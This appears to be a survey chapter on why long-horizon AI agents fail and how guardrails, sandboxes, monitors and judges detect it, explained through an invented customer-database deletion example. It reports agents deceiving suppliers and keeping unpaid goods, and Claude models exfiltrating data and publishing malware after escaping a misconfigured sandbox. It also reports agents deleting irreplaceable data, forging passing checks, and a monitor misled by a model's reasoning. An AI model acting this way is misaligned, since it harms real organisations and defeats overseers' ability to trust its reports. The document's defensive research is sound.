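Current models rarely seem to fail this way. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has replaced it with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers demand refunds. Each run simulates a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 is listed at $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. The average balances don't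 show whether an occasional run still fails this way.

The remaining problems include deception by agents that stay coherent and make money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 but kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 but quoted fake price histories to suppliers. Most real businesses would count this deception as a failure.

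The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a benchmark in which models run a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the benchmark and even recalled details of the original paper, but the caution that came with this hurt its business. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount.

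Agents still have a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. In *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark with 20 machines and a shared warehouse, four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

### Matching measures to faults

The best-known classification of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from a close reading of 150 logs, then used a model to label more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups:

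- System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures.
- Poor coordination between agents accounted for 32.3%.
- Missing or faulty verification accounted for 23.5%.

The largest group's name is a little misleading. The group includes failures where agents disobey the task description or repeat steps, so the 44.2% isn't an estimate of how many failures a better-designed system would prevent.

MAST's labels describe symptoms, which can each have several causes. Wang and colleagues applied the labels to their own runs and found "incorrect verification" in 44 of them. The causes were 16 wrong decisions, 16 inventions, 6 garbled handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Telling the verifier to be more careful would not fix all of these, because it needs to look for a source to catch an invented fact and needs the user's original request to catch a garbled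 handoff. Without that request, it may approve a good answer to the wrong question.

MAST also misses many faults that arise when people build and maintain agent systems. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), 39 of 50 failures sampled from GitHub didn't fit any MAST type. MAST does, however, draw finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have reached the fault in each run. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have reached it in 74% of runs, the highest share. A task contract, which fixes the goal and the permitted actions at the start, could have reached it in 67%. Checking beliefs against the files or web pages could have reached it in 43%, a rule for stopping stalled runs in 40%, and requiring a source for every stored fact in 38%. These are upper limits, since a safeguard can reach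 a fault without catching it. For example, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most of the failing runs even though it could read the log.

Wang and colleagues don't break these figures down by fault type. The table pairs their fault types with measures that inspect the relevant information.

| Type of fault | Share of the 95 runs | Measure that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Independent judge, or a limit on permitted actions |
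| Invented fact or result | 26% | Required source for every stored fact |
| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | Fresh look at the file, page or account before acting on it |
| Garbled handoff between agents | 8% | Comparison of the handoff with the user's original request |
| Faulty connection to a tool or model | 7% | Checks on inputs and outputs, and a harness that reports crashes as crashes |
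| Defective task description | 4% | Agreed conditions for success, or a question to the user, before work starts |
| Problem in an outside system | 1% | Retry, another route or a handover to a person |

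## What guardrails consist of and how they act on a run

Most of the measures in that table inspect an action before it runs or limit what it can affect. A harness can apply such guardrails at about eight points, from the permissions it grants before the first step to the budget that ends the run. OpenAI advises developers to combine several guardrails, because a single one is unlikely to give enough protection.

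An invented example shows what each kind of guardrail can do. A company asks an agent to delete the 40 test accounts left in its customer database after a software trial. Hundreds of steps into the run, the agent misreads a note and concludes that every inactive account is a test account. It calls the deletion tool with the filter "status is inactive", which matches the accounts of 12,000 real customers.

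### Permissions and input checks

Before the run starts, the harness sets which tools the agent gets and what its login allows. This works best when the task doesn't need the dangerous tool. In this case the agent needs it, because the company asked for a deletion. A login that could delete only accounts created during the trial would stop the call, but someone has to think of that limit in advance.

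Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured how much protection a plain list of allowed tools gives. For each task, a model read the request and listed the tools the agent would need. The researchers then assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely, and determined which harmful goals the list still ruled out. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks in simulated email, chat, travel and banking, the lists ruled out 83% to 87% of the goals. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, they ruled out only 32%, because most of the harmful goals used tools the task required.

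Stricter permissions can stop an agent from doing its job. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, gave agents read-only access in seven business settings and then planted malicious instructions. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Task completion held steady only in telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely change anything.

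Input checks read the text that comes into the agent and can refuse a request before the model acts on it. OpenAI lists classifiers for unsafe or off-topic requests and simple rules such as length limits and blocklists. These checks would pass the company's request because it is reasonable, and the agent's mistake comes hundreds of steps later.

A check on the user's message also misses text that arrives in a web page, an email or a tool result. One alternative is to stop such text from steering the agent at all. CaMeL, a system cited in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), keeps untrusted data apart from the instructions that control the run.

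In OpenAI's toolkit for developers, guardrails run alongside the agent by default and interrupt it if they find a problem. This saves time, but it is poorly suited to deletions because a fast action could finish before the check does.

### Rules about the call

Once the model proposes a tool call, the harness can check whether the tool exists, whether the required fields are present and whether the values have the right type. Sankar and colleagues also tested agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where about a third of the 1,702 calls their system stopped were malformed or named a tool the agent didn't have. The deletion call would pass these format checks because its filter is valid, but they don't test whether the agent is allowed to make the call.

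Rules about content address the second question. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for them. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. A rule for the customer database could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_bulk_delete
trigger
    delete_customers
check
    matches_more_than_100
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

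The harness intercepts the call, runs the check (a short program that a developer writes) and asks the user before continuing. This check would catch the deletion of 12,000 accounts but not a mistaken deletion of 90. Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the run, carry out a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the language on an agent in a simulated household. The agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in each of ten categories without rules, and none with them. With the rules in place, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds. The rules for an agent that writes and runs code held 333 programs for review, and the reviewers released 58 as harmless.

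The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules handle risks that nobody has listed. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a tenth of the examples, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. Some of o1's rules covered only the files named in the examples, while others were too broad. For example, o1 banned all pouring when given a vague instruction to prevent unsafe pouring, which also stops the agent from watering a plant.

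### Rules that depend on earlier steps

On a long run, whether an action is acceptable often depends on what has already happened. An AgentSpec condition can read the run so far, but unlike several later systems, AgentSpec has no built-in way to express "only after" or "at most once".

LeanGuard, the system that Sankar and colleagues built, uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its rules can require that an event happened earlier in the run, or that a condition has held ever since. It decides each call by the formula

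$$\text{allow} \iff \Big(\bigvee_{p} p\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{r} r\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{f} \neg f\Big) \wedge \text{no errors}$$

The checker allows a call only if at least one permit $p$ covers it, every requirement $r$ holds, no prohibition $f$ applies, and every check runs without error. It therefore refuses a call when information is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved that the checker applies the rules exactly as their formal definition says. The proof doesn't show that the rules are right, and it assumes that every action with consequences passes through the checker.

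On τ²-bench, five open Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something when they ran unguarded, and none when they ran with LeanGuard. Judging by that small number, most of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped would have done no harm. The most common problem was missing authority, such as a change that the customer hadn't confirmed. Other calls came in the wrong order, such as cancelling a flight before looking it up.

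How the harness words a refusal also affects the run. With a bare refusal, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, it fell only to 70.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The added explanation also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, since agents repeated fewer of them.

Fixed policies suit an agent with one job. For general-purpose agents, Tiffany and colleagues built Sapien, which writes new rules for every task. Before the run begins, a model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so nobody can tamper with the rules by planting text in those sources. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the rules require it to list the transactions first. They then allow a payment only to a sender on that list and only for an amount on it.

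An equivalent rule for the customer database would let the agent delete only accounts that appear in the trial's records. It would block the mistaken call regardless of the agent's reasoning about inactive accounts.

Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the harmful goals on AgentDojo. On the full Toolathlon set it ruled out 65%, twice as many as the plain tool lists, and task success stayed within 4% of an unrestricted agent's. Most of the goals it failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as whether a summary is faithful to a document, which a fixed rule can't check. Writing the rules took about two and a half minutes per Toolathlon task. The rules sometimes relied on wrong assumptions about what the agent would find. For example, one used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

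Other successors extend the idea in different directions:

- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers rules that depend on what several agents have done.
- *VIGIL* (2026) checks the order of calls and how their inputs relate to earlier outputs.
- *Soteria* (2026) pairs each block with a way forward, taken from a plan that the system has already verified.
- Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a model to translate written policies into Cedar, an existing language for access rules.

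A guardrail can also change the information available to the agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a calendar and then writes an email. A strict rule would forbid the email, while a more flexible one would first remove unrelated events from the agent's context so that it can't leak them.

### Models that judge risk

Rules cover only risks that a person or model has described in advance. A model that reads each call in context might also detect problems that no rule describes. In the deletion example, it could compare the filter with the original request and detect that inactive customers are not the same as leftover test accounts.

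*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 580 office scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, the tool results contained a problem such as an error, missing data or planted instructions. Before each tool call, three checks ran in parallel, looking for invalid arguments, a necessary tool the agent had skipped, and redundant or irrelevant calls. The harness then let the call pass or returned corrective feedback. If the problem remained after two retries, the harness blocked the call and alerted a person. The paper describes the checks as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out all three.

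Without the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 and failed 2 of the 429, so its success rate rose from 74% to 79%. All six models improved, by between 2.8 and 7.7 percentage points.

The baseline was to put safety instructions in the system prompt instead. This raised Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's, although it raised the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2's by 5.5. Restating forgotten constraints in the prompt has the same weakness, because the model still has to follow them.

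The checks did not prevent four out of five of Opus 4.5's failures. One likely reason is that the most common failure was leaving out a necessary call, and a check that runs before tool calls has nothing to inspect when an agent stops too early. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the grader may miss the same errors as the guardrail. The scenarios are short, with an average of two steps that depend on each other. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on one-step scenarios and 51% on those with seven, so results on runs of hundreds of steps could be quite different.

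Asking a large model to review every action is also slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor to do this instead. It focuses mainly on risk that builds up gradually. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace and later create a public link, which exposes the file even though each step looks routine.

At each step, DreamGuard works as follows:

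1. An existing language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A small network updates a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts the state that would follow the action.
3. From that prediction, the system calculates the risk that this action will cause harm directly, and the risk that the run is heading for harm within about three steps.
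4. It smooths the second score over recent steps, combines it with the first and then passes, holds or blocks the action.

The summary doesn't grow with the run, so checks don't get slower as the run gets longer. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with about 6.3 seconds for GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action. Over 2,000 actions, the checks would take about 50 seconds in total, compared with three and a half hours for GuardAgent.

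Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk accumulates, and tested it on the rest. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. GuardAgent and another predictor, TRACES, each did so in 87.1% of unsafe runs, but they raised false alarms on 66.7% and 33.3% of safe runs, respectively.

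Every detection and false-alarm rate in the SafetyDrift results is a multiple of 1/27, so the test probably included only about 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. If so, DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and raised one false alarm.

It did less well on three other benchmarks, where it kept the thresholds set on SafetyDrift:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs with a false alarm | Average lead over the hazard |
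|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.6 steps |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.3 steps |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.3 steps |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.6 steps |

These three benchmarks mostly contain immediate hazards, so there is less to warn about in advance. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. TRACES did so in 48.4%, but with far more false alarms.

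Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases of at most six steps. With DreamGuard, 35 of the unsafe cases ended safely, up from 9 without a guardrail, and the agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks, down from 49. With TS-Guard, the best competitor, 32 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks. These results are encouraging, but the cases were too short to test how the guardrail performs on long runs.

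A predictor of this kind might well allow the mistaken deletion, because it estimates how dangerous a run looks, and deleting inactive accounts may look no more dangerous than deleting test accounts.

### Sandboxes, and what happened when one was open

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. It doesn't check whether an action is sensible. If the agent works on a copy of the customer database, the 12,000 accounts disappear only from the copy, and someone can spot the mistake. But the company wants the real test accounts gone, so the deletion eventually has to run on the real database.

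The protection also depends on the boundary being where people think it is. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which it wasn't. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise against a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left it connected. The models then gained access to the systems of real organisations. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect released products, so there were few other protections when the isolation failed.

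The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but they discounted or misinterpreted it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

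Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case from several points in the log with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it realised it was on the real internet, but in most reruns it continued.

Anthropic then tested which of its other guardrails would have intervened. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Because these tests used known incidents, they probably overstate how well the guardrails work.

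One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A judge in the customer database example could likewise accept the deletion if it relied on the agent's statement that inactive accounts are test accounts, so it needs to check the accounts themselves.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but that it can only ever be one layer among several. Two other cases from the same summer support the second point. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just disclosed a case in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately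 gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better models have reduced the problem, but the rate is still far too high to go without the other layers.

### Output checks and limits on the run

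An output check scans what the agent is about to tell the user and can remove personal data or block harmful content. In the example, the agent would politely report that it had deleted the leftover test accounts. The message would not trigger a privacy or content filter, and the customers' records would already be gone.

Output checks are still necessary because some harm lies entirely in the text of the agent's reply. LeanGuard inspects only tool calls, and Sankar and colleagues found that attacks aimed at the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

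Limits on steps, time, money and retries are the crudest guardrails. They require no understanding of the task, so they can end loops that pass every other check, such as the renamed account's 81 identical waiting turns. When a run reaches its limit, the harness can stop it or hand it to a person. These limits would not prevent the mistaken deletion, which takes one quick and cheap call.

A limit on effects, such as a cap of 100 deleted records per run, would work better. It would stop the call and, unlike the rule above, count deletions across the whole run. OpenAI suggests rating each tool by whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Those ratings could determine which tools need a cap, an extra check or human approval.

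### The false-alarm sum

Each added layer raises the chance of stopping the mistaken deletion, but also of stopping a correct action, and these false stops add up over a long run. If a check wrongly stops a share $f$ of safe actions, a run with $n$ safe actions will have $fn$ false stops on average. If the false stops are independent, the chance of having none is $(1-f)^n$.

A check that is wrong on 0.5% of safe actions therefore stops a 2,000-action run about ten times:

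| Safe actions wrongly stopped | Average false stops in 2,000 actions | Chance of no false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.005% | 0.1 | 90% |

Eight such checks, each wrong on a different 0.5% of actions, would stop the run about 80 times.

Published false-alarm rates are easy to misread because most of them count runs or scenarios rather than steps. Naik and colleagues also report a rate of 0.5%, which is 2 of 429 scenarios. At about two steps per scenario, that is roughly one harmful false stop every 450 steps, or four or five in 2,000. This count excludes any false stops from which the agent recovered.

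DreamGuard's rates are also per run, so if a long job resembled 20 ASSE-Security runs in a row, it would have about a 13% chance of finishing without a false alarm. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules raised false alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's threshold using the highest risk score in each safe run, which directly controls false alarms per run. But a longer run has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on short runs may cause too many false alarms on long ones.

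How much a false stop harms a run depends on what the harness does next. If every stop ends the run, a check that wrongly stops 0.5% of safe actions makes a 2,000-action task practically impossible. If the harness explains the problem and lets the agent try again, most stops may delay the run by only a few seconds. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. At that rate, an agent would fail to resolve one or two out of ten false stops within one retry.

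Agents recovered much less often on AgentDojo, where an allowed call followed only 31% of the blocked ones. Most of the blocks there stopped the change the user had asked for, such as updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it. These false alarms aren't independent, because the same rule blocks the same necessary action every time. In the Toolathlon comparison, some agents that had only a plain list of tools kept requesting a missing tool until they reached the limit of 200 retries.

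## Detecting errors: tool messages, tests, judges and votes

An agent learns that something is wrong when a guardrail blocks its call or a tool returns an error message, although many of these error messages are too vague to act on. Other errors produce no message, so the agent or its harness has to look for them.

### What a useful error message contains

Suppose the agent cleaning up the customer database uses the right filter this time. It asks the tool to delete the 40 test accounts, but the connection drops after the 25th. A carelessly written tool might return only this:

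```
Error: request failed
```

The agent can't tell whether the tool deleted all of the accounts, some of them or none. It might repeat the call, give up or report that nothing has changed. To choose well, it needs to know what failed, whether anything changed and whether a retry is safe:

```
{
  "ok": false,
  "reason": "CONNECTION_LOST",
  "failed": "Connection dropped after 25 of 40 deletions.",
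  "changed": "25 accounts deleted. 15 remain.",
  "retry": "Safe. The tool skips accounts already deleted."
}
```

The "changed" line matters most for tools with side effects. If a payment tool reports a failure but omits that the money moved, the agent may retry and pay twice. When a request times out, the other system may have carried it out anyway. The line should then read "unknown" and include a way to find out, such as a call that lists the remaining test accounts.

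*Agent error handling*, a guide for developers who build agents with Google's Genkit framework, recommends that tools return a structured result like this one when the model can recover. For example, if an order number doesn't exist, the tool returns the code `ORDER_NOT_FOUND` with advice to ask the user to check the number. If the system can't safely continue, such as during a database outage or after a failed login, the tool should raise an exception instead. The exception ends the agent's turn and passes the problem to the program that called the agent.

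The guide also distinguishes a search that fails from one that finds nothing. If the database is down and the tool returns an empty list, the error is hidden, and the agent will reasonably conclude that the order it searched for doesn't exist.

The right response to an error depends on its type. If a service is overloaded, the agent should wait before retrying, and if an argument is invalid, it should change the request. Neither response may help when a guardrail has refused the request. Genkit's Go version hides the error type from remote callers by reporting every failed tool as an "internal" error. When one of several tools in the same round raises an exception, it also discards the results of the tools that succeeded. If one of those tools made a payment, the history from which the agent resumes doesn't include it, so the harness needs a separate record of side effects.

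Even an accurate error message can mislead an agent. In the run described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro misinterpreted a message that `sudo` couldn't be found as a lack of permission. That mistake would have been less likely if the message had added that `sudo` wasn't installed and that the command might work without it. Other commands fail without printing anything, like the one that led GPT-5 to build a website in the wrong folder. A harness can expose such failures by always returning the command's exit code, which is zero when the command succeeds.

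### Checks for silent errors

A visible error often results from an earlier mistake that went unnoticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* used two language models to sort 6,967 mistakes by type and by whether each was new or followed from an earlier one. Mistakes in the agent's actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repeats, made up 45% of the total, but only 35% of these were new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. The two models often disagreed about which mistakes were new (a kappa of 0.64), so these shares are approximate. An agent that corrects a rejected command without checking why it wrote that command will often leave the original mistake in place.

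Finding the original mistake takes information that the agent lacks or has ignored, which the harness can sometimes get from the environment. In the renamed-account run, for example, the harness could have compared the recipient's name in the chat system with the name in the task. This works only if the harness can read the relevant state and knows what it should be.

Automatic tests define the right result, but someone has to write them before the work is finished. In the same study, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Agents doing command-line tasks usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers suggest that the software agents may have succeeded more often because software projects provide failing tests and detailed error reports. They present the contrast as suggestive because they didn't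 try removing the tests and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

Tests cover only what their writers thought of. In one study, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark counted the task as solved. Across all their runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. The agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. A keyword search missed 77% of the actions because most looked dangerous only in context.

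Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. This happened mostly in open-ended scientific work, where no automatic test could expose it. Where tests exist, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the copy used to decide whether it has finished.

Source records help expose invented facts by linking each fact the agent stores to the tool result it came from. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary integrity checks can't catch these inventions, because they confirm only that a stored item is unchanged, and it may have been wrong from the start. The harness should create the links itself, since a model that invents a fact can also invent a source for it. With such links, the verifier that approved gyms with "simulated" distances would have found no map search behind them. If the agent misreads a real source, the link will still look valid, so someone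 has to open the source and compare it with the stored fact.

An independent judge, usually a second model, can make that comparison. It needs the user's original request and the raw tool results, because a judge that relies on the agent's account can repeat the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

### How well judges find mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests judges against human readers. The researchers collected 2,518 runs from three benchmarks: SWE-bench (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and BixBench (analysis of biological data). The agents used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The average run had 28 steps on SWE-bench, 33 on Terminal-Bench and 10 on BixBench, and the longest run had about 200.

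Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that led away from any path to a solution. The first two people agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and where it was (0.73).

The researchers then gave 1,423 of the runs to six models and asked each to find the first mistake, if there was one. The table shows the results for three of these judges. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall the researchers report.

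| Judge and benchmark | Found the exact first mistake | Flagged a flawed run | Flagged a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench | 22% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 27% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 7% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench | 32% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench | 30% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench | 25% | 92% | 51% |

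No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the flawed runs on these two benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half of them, which would save a programmer a lot of reading. On BixBench it found the exact step 63% of the time, partly because its ten-step runs have fewer steps to choose from.

The researchers conclude that judges are much better at telling whether a run went wrong than where, but their figures support this only weakly. They score judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that are flawed with the share of flawed runs that the judge flags. The best F1 was 69.9% on SWE-bench and 88.2% on Terminal-Bench. But a judge that flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%, because so many of the runs are flawed. The judges clearly beat that baseline only on BixBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 80% and the baseline was 54%.

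A harness that relied on GPT-5.5 to stop flawed runs would also have stopped most of the flawless ones, while one that relied on Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed two-thirds of the flawed software runs. Newer models may do better, but looking for a first mistake doesn't help when a failure builds up gradually. For that reason, the readers found no single turning point in about 43% of the runs that failed their task.

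### Training a small judge

The same researchers also trained a judge, Scout, from a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They first gave Gemini 3 Flash the human labels for each run and had it write out why each step was right or wrong. Scout learned to imitate these analyses from 1,904 runs, and then improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. For a flawed run, the reward was

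$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout accepts, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches, and $v$ is 1 if it gives the right verdict on the whole run and 0 otherwise. The researchers multiply the two shares because an average would give half marks to a judge that accepts everything. With the product, such a judge scores zero on the steps. For a flawless run, the first term is 0.7 only if Scout accepts every step.

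Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in scientific runs, which its training data left out. It was also used to choose between several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81.8%. Choosing between attempts gave 90.2% with Scout, 84.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, so choosing with a poor judge can be worse than making a single attempt.

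The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified and BixBench. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout solved 78.0% of tasks and the best single agent in the comparison solved 76.8%, a difference of about six tasks out of 500. On BixBench, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Retries help only if something can identify the successful attempt, which Scout can partly do. Each attempt must run in its own copy of the environment, because five attempts on a live customer database would make five sets of changes. The researchers suggest that a judge like Scout could also flag mistakes during a run, but they tested it only on finished runs. The poor results of Zhao and colleagues' monitor suggest that flagging mistakes during a run is harder.

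### Agents that check themselves

Asking the agent to review its own work is cheaper than running a second model. In 2024, researchers found that language models were poor at correcting their own reasoning. Many engineers still cite that result as a reason to use outside checks, but the models tested are now several generations old. Newer agents often repair their mistakes, and in most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent recovered from at least one.

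Newer agents still usually need an external signal to notice their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that agents eventually acknowledged their first mistake in 61.5% of the runs that contained one, usually after the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. The judge models could count only what the agents wrote down, and the researchers call the result directional because the samples were small. The runs come from a mixture of models, so the best current ones may do better.

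If the pattern holds, telling an agent to rerun the tests or reopen the file will work better than telling it to "check your work", because it gives the model new evidence. An agent told only to check its work may just reread the history that misled it.

### Voting on tiny steps

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, since random mistakes should rarely match. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small model through more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake.

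The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. With 20 disks, this takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out all earlier history, so a long context couldn't cause errors.

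For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. Let $e$ be the chance that a single answer is wrong. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other, and the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, taking a single answer per move would leave practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%. Requiring a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move and raises the chance to 99.9%.

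Solving for $k$ gives the smallest lead that completes $n$ steps with probability $s$:

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(s^{-1/n}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as these values for a 95% chance of success show:

| Error rate per answer | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
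|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, so most moves needed only three answers. The method depends on very small steps. If one call covered several moves, two answers would match only if the whole sequence matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The experiment strongly supports the weak version of the claim about error handling. Adding a simple check took the same model from almost certain failure to a perfect run. Most agent work meets neither of the two conditions that made this possible.

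### When votes fail

The formulas assume that wrong answers occur independently, but in the full puzzle some moves got wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. The worst was step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. An early trial on 10,000 random moves had been consistent with independence, since no move went wrong in both of two runs.

In that case, the prompt listed each peg's disks with the top disk last. In the two wrong answers printed as examples, the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. Both answers gave the same move but wrote the resulting position differently. They counted as different answers because votes had to match on both the move and the position. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples.

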